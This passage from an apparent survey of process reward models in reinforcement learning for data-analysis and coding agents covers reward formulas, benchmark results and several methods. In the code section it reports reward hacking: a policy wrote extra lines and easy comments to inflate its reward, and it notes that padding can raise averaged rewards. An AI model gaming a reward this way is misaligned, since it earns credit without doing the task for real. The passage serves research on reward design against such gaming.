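$$R = (1-\beta)\,o + \beta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here o is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of steps, r is DataPRM's score for a step, and β is 0.5. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagrees with the result check, the check's result replaces that score.

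With this replacement, an attempt with a right result always gets a higher reward than one with a wrong result. A right result adds 0.5 for the result and at least 0.5/T for the last step, so the reward is above 0.5. A wrong result adds nothing for either, so the reward stays below 0.5 even if every other step scores 1. As with other averages, padding can still raise the reward. A failed attempt gets 0.375 with three good steps out of four and 0.45 with nine out of ten.

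GRPO turns this total into one advantage for the whole attempt, so any training gain comes from ranking attempts more finely, not from crediting individual steps.

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. After training, it scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two other data-analysis benchmarks. On both, it beat a policy trained only on results. Its chance of solving a task within three attempts also rose, while the results-only policy's did not. The results-only policy soon produced only a narrow range of responses, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps.

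DataPRM improved accuracy both as a reranker and as a training reward, but the policies and benchmarks differed, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared. The team didn't measure whether the trained agent made fewer of the silent errors that motivated the work.

Many agent tasks have no result that a program can check. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) reports that training on such tasks depends heavily on how the process and outcome rewards are scaled. Training progressed steadily with the paper's own normalization method, but could collapse when the rewards were simply added together or left unscaled.

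### Code

Unit tests can check code as an answer key checks math, but only once the program is complete. Wrong code seldom passes a good set of tests, so the main reason to score each line is to give feedback earlier. Dai, Wu and colleagues tested this with PPO in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024). They gave each line a hard label like Math-Shepherd's, using up to 20 completions and unit tests instead of an answer key. They used binary search to find the point from which no completion passed the tests.

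The policy exploited the PRM by writing extra lines to collect more reward, so the team divided each line's reward by the number of lines. It could still gain reward by writing comments, which are easier to get right than code, so they labelled comments as neutral. They also gave the PRM ten times as much weight when a program failed its tests as when it passed. To limit distribution shift, they trained the PRM on programs from four stages of an earlier training run.

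The PRM could reward each line, or it could supply the starting weights for PPO's value model, a role that gives the policy no direct reward. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of 612 programming tasks.

| Role of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None, unit tests only | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Reward for each line | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Starting weights for the value model | 29.6% | 28.2% |
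| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The line rewards alone added about a point or less. For Qwen, most of the gain came from the better value model. The PRM helped with programs longer than about 100 tokens and made little difference to shorter ones. Dai and colleagues also plot "Best-of-K" results, where a problem counts as solved if any of K programs passes the tests. They don't use the PRM to choose among those programs, so the study provides evidence about its use only in training.

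*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning that a model writes before its code, and rewards that reasoning only if the code passes every test. With GRPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over several coding benchmarks to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% when only the tests were used. The reward model preferred the better of two pieces of reasoning about the same programming problem in only 62.6% of 219 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An unreliable reward model can apparently still help if the tests prevent it from rewarding wrong code.

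*HaPRL* (2026) applies the same rule to an agent that searches for visual information, multiplying the process score by 1 for a right answer and by 0 for a wrong one. Both designs can separate well-reasoned successes from lucky ones when every attempt is right, but they give the policy no signal about its reasoning when every attempt is wrong. VeriGate instead uses its PRM only in groups with no right answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps process scores for wrong solutions but centres them, so that they can raise a wrong solution's reward only relative to other wrong ones.
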